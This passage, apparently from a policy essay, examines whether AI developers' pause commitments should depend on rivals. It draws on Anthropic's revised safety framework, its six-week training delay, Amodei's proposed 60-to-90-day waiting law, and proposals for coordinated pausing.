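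The index did little to discourage the retreat. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the company's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026. Reviewers liked the new framework's detail and its provisions for outside review, which may be real improvements. But Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise and still had the best grade in that domain, so its rivals could reasonably conclude that they would lose little by doing the same.

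AI developers can loosen the same restrictions without copying one another. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped bans on military use of their models. They may have been watching one another, but the prospect of Pentagon money would have tempted each of them anyway. Anthropic did give up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, so a developer can keep a limit even when doing so is expensive.

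### Why developers want the clauses

The usual argument for a competitor clause is that a careful developer can't make the world safer by stopping alone, because the others carry on and someone less careful takes the lead. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He also thinks a leading company has more influence on the rest of the industry, though he accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

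Honesty is another reason to make a promise conditional. If a company would break an unconditional promise under pressure, then with a conditional one, governments at least know not to rely on it.

The review panel disagrees and wants a pause commitment to be "a genuine and unilateral red line", because a company is most likely to need the promise when a rival is pressing ahead. A clause that releases the company at that moment removes most of the protection. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race on capability as well as safety, and that even the best current safety practice is inadequate. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for staying ahead no matter what.

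Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be policing itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race. Its lead matters because the company in front can slow down most easily. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can be more careful as its lead grows.

Anthropic has shown that a developer can slow down somewhat without waiting for others. In November 2026 it said that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on its successor's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. The strongest argument against stopping alone therefore applies only to a long pause, not to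 every delay.

But the same measures suggest that competitors affect how far Anthropic will go alone. Amodei proposes a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one, at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. Anthropic's wait is experimental, so the company may lengthen it, but we would expect this difference from a developer that fears losing ground. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligent AI, replied to the proposals that "laws are better" than blog posts.

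A promise that depends on rivals can also make developers more cautious. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer and the others all pause the relevant work until they have adequate precautions in place. In the simplest version, participation is voluntary and depends on public pressure, which a league table could help create.

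The developers have so far accepted only the general idea of a pause. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported having the option to slow or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive also said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, this support all depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that outsiders can verify. No company has promised to stop first, or said what would trigger the pause or who would decide when it ended.
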